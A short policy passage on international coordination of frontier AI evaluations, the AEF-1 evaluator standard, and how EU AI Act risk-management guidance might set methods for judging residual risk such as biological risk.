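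International work has concentrated on testing. Ten members, including the EU, the United States, Japan and Kenya, coordinate their evaluation methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom, which is coordinating the network in 2026, promised to document best practice that year. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers outside evaluators' independence, access and transparency. These efforts could make the evidence for a release decision more reliable, but they do not address how much risk to accept.

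In October, GovAI still found that companies had considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risk, and said that some of its recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. A European risk management standard for high-risk systems could influence the AI Office's guidance, because Article 9 requires a judgment on the overall residual risk. If the standard followed the guidance to ISO 14971, providers would be expected to fix a method in advance and look for risks that interact, but they could choose the method themselves.
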